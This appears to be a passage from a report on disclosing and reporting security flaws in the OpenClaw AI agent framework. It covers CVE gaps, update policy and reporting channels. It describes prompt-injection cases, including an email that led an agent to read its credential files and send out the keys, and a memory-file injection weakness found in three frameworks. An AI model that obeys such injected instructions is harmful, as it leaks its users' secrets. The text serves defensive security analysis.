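X-Force, IBM's security research group, warns that OpenClaw flaws are being disclosed faster than they receive CVE numbers, and that flaws without numbers may not show up in scanners or automated reports. The warning concerns ordinary software vulnerabilities. X-Force doesn't mention prompt injections in it and discusses malicious skills separately.

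The size of the gap depends on the scanner. GitLab's *GHSA-6g25-pc82-vfwp* (2026) lists a flaw in OpenClaw's Mac application under its GitHub identifier, with no CVE number, and GitLab offers to detect it. A tool that waits for CVE numbers could be weeks behind. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, warned of several OpenClaw flaws on 6 April and added CVE numbers on 20 and 23 April, according to the copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL (2026). For a warning of 30 March, the BSI added the first numbers after one day and others after three weeks, according to another CIRCL copy.

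Assigning CVE numbers faster wouldn't help much with malicious skills or prompt injections. A CVE number identifies a mistake in a product, but a malicious skill does what its publisher intended. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, describes an email that made an OpenClaw agent read its credential files and send out the keys. Nobody assigned the attack a CVE number, because it used the agent's instructions rather than a defect in its code.

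OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar distinction. In July, they published an advisory about a flaw that could send the gateway's credentials to an address the model had chosen. In the text, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), they add that installed plugins remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval rule. The theft of the same credentials by a plugin that crossed no such boundary would therefore not count as a flaw in OpenClaw.

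Some prompt injections do get CVE numbers. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a weakness in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data by sending an email. Microsoft could fix the weakness on its own servers, so the number identified a specific defect with a known fix. For a malicious skill, the bookkeeper needs to know the skill's name and fingerprint, since updating OpenClaw may not remove it.

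### A weakness in several programs at once

Coordinated disclosure assumes that there is one product and one group of people who can fix it. Zha and Wang studied a weakness in a design where an agent saves text to a file and later reads it back as instructions. They found it in three frameworks, and a fix in one would leave the others vulnerable.

Zha and Wang told the maintainers of all three frameworks before releasing their paper. In it, they describe the general weakness, how they found it, the overall results and a defence. They omit the frameworks' names and versions, the vulnerable files' paths, the attack texts and the scripts, and plan to withhold these until mitigations are available or an agreed date arrives.

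This gives the three projects time to fix the flaw without hiding it from everyone else. A developer of a fourth framework can recognise the design and start fixing it. The bookkeeper gains less, because an owner can't tell from the paper whether their agent is affected.

The secrecy may also offer little protection. Zha and Wang name OpenClaw and NanoClaw as examples of the type of agent they mean, though they don't say whether they tested either. The frameworks are open source, so an attacker who has read how the analysis works could build a similar tool and search any agent's code. The attack texts are probably the most useful part to withhold, since the researchers needed three language models to produce wording that survives retelling.

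The three projects may not finish their fixes at the same time. If one releases its fix early, the public code could reveal how to attack the other two. If all three wait for the slowest, their owners stay vulnerable for longer. One project might also decide that the behaviour is intended, as OpenClaw's maintainers do with trusted plugins, and then it won't release a fix. An agreed date prevents an endless wait, but the paper doesn't give one.

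### How long to wait before publishing

Owners learn from advisories which version they need and how urgently, but attackers read them too. *The Industrialization of Botnets* (Verma, Patel and Dulude) reports that botnets now exploit flaws within hours of disclosure and that their operators watch public vulnerability sources. In the laboratory, the adaptive worm turned new advisories into working attacks without human help.

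Publishing less about flaws, or publishing later, protects owners less than it used to if attackers can quickly find the flaws themselves. Darktrace's *Mythos vs Ethos* (2026) argues that AI lets attackers exploit flaws before anyone has disclosed them. Darktrace sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, so it profits from that conclusion, but Ethiack's tester did find a serious flaw in under two hours. Verma and colleagues also found that botnets keep using old flaws that owners haven't patched, so a later advisory wouldn't help owners who never update.

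In open-source software, a fix reveals the flaw to skilled attackers, who can read the code. Releasing the fix unannounced therefore mainly keeps owners from learning about it. Whoever finds the flaw can still withhold the exploit code, which most owners don't need. A reasonable compromise is to announce the version number and urgency on release day and publish the technical details later.

A fixed deadline determines how long to wait before publishing a flaw's details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives maintainers 90 days to produce a fix. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can update. OpenClaw's maintainers needed only four days, so the 30 days for users to update would have mattered more.

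SecurityScorecard's figure gives a rough idea of what 30 days would achieve. If 22% of the remaining owners update every ten days, the share still unpatched after t days is

0.78^(t/10),

which is 47% after 30 days and 11% after 90. A month's delay would thus protect about half the owners. The true rate probably falls over time, because the most attentive owners update first.

The finder or the maintainers can also warn selected parties before everyone else. Linux distributors do this on a private mailing list, where they may keep a flaw secret for up to 14 days while they prepare updates. Nobody has a list of all the owners in a federated network, but a few companies could reach many of them. By Rao's figures, Alibaba Cloud hosted nearly half the exposed panels, so with an early warning it could have corrected any old templates before publication. The warning would not have reached the bookkeeper,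 whose agent runs on a home computer. Every extra recipient might also leak the warning, and an attacker could set up a small hosting company to get on the list.

Automatic updates would help the bookkeeper most, because their agent's software could install a fix within hours even if they never read an advisory. But anyone who took over the update channel could install malware on every node that used it. In 2020, attackers hid malware in an update to SolarWinds network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A malicious OpenClaw release could spread the same way, and the attacker wouldn't need to get any language model to follow malicious instructions.

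In its notice, the University of Toronto urges people to update OpenClaw but also advises them to turn off automatic downloads from npm, the public code registry, and to review packages first. This advice is awkward to follow because few owners can review a whole release, and the flaw stays open while they try.

Some precautions would make automatic updates safer. The updater could require signatures from two maintainers, so that a thief couldn't publish a release with one stolen account. The maintainers could also send each release to 1% of nodes first. In a network of 40,000, a bad release would then reach 400 machines before anyone could stop it, but fixes would also take longer to reach the other 39,600, leaving them vulnerable in the meantime. The updater should run outside the agent, because an infected agent might otherwise block the fix.

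Manual updates have risks too. Beardslee reports that attackers registered lookalike web addresses within seconds of each change to OpenClaw's name. In late January, anyone sending an honest notice would have told Clawdbot users to install something called OpenClaw immediately, and so would a scammer. Signed automatic updates are probably the better choice for an owner like the bookkeeper, because the failure to patch is well documented and a malicious release would also affect many people who update promptly by hand.

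### Where to report a flaw

By late 2026, there were several places to report a flaw or an attack, each with a different purpose.

| Channel | What it handles | Is reporting compulsory? | Are hobby projects covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE programme | Individual flaws in products | No | Yes |
| GitHub advisories | Flaws in software projects | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | No | Yes, as subjects of case studies |
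| CISA's AI playbook | Incidents and flaws that organisations share with the US government | No | Not excluded, but written for organisations |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws under active attack, and severe incidents | Yes, for manufacturers | No, if the project is non-commercial |

The CVE programme depends on US government money and came close to losing it in April 2025. Since then, CIRCL has promoted GCVE, a system in which independent organisations can issue their own identifiers. So far it may not change much for OpenClaw's owners, since the GCVE number for the flaw VulnCheck handled repeats the CVE number.

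On GitHub, maintainers can publish an advisory without waiting for approval, which is why OpenClaw's appeared there first. But GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of its advisories, according to daily.dev's summary. Some are also duplicates. OSV's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) records a second entry for the token leak, and GitHub withdrew that entry after about 20 hours.

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, can include things that don't qualify for a CVE number. In its investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher made a malicious skill look trustworthy by exploiting flaws in a programming interface. The skill got more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. Since 2024, MITRE has also run a scheme that lets organisations share anonymised reports of AI incidents. Defenders can learn how an attack works from such reports, but a scanner can't use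 them to check whether the bookkeeper's machine is affected.

Listing a flaw in more databases doesn't always add information. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the CVE description of the token leak. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) claims that researchers had confirmed active exploitation of exposed systems. For the token leak, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted only a proof of concept five days earlier, and the University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

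CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains what AI developers and users can voluntarily report to the agency and how the agency and its partners handle that information. It's most useful to companies with security staff.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the five that imposes duties. Its reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

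A company that sells an agent built on OpenClaw in the EU would probably count as a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who publishes free software without any commercial activity does not. OpenClaw itself may fall in between. According to Beardslee, Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would maintain the project. The Act has lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use, but those duties apply only from December 2027.

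The reporting duty also begins only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. The token leak would not have qualified on the evidence CISA had on 3 February, even though most exposed gateways were probably still vulnerable to it. The Act doesn't require owners to install a fix, so the bookkeeper's node could remain vulnerable even if everyone with a legal duty had fulfilled that duty.
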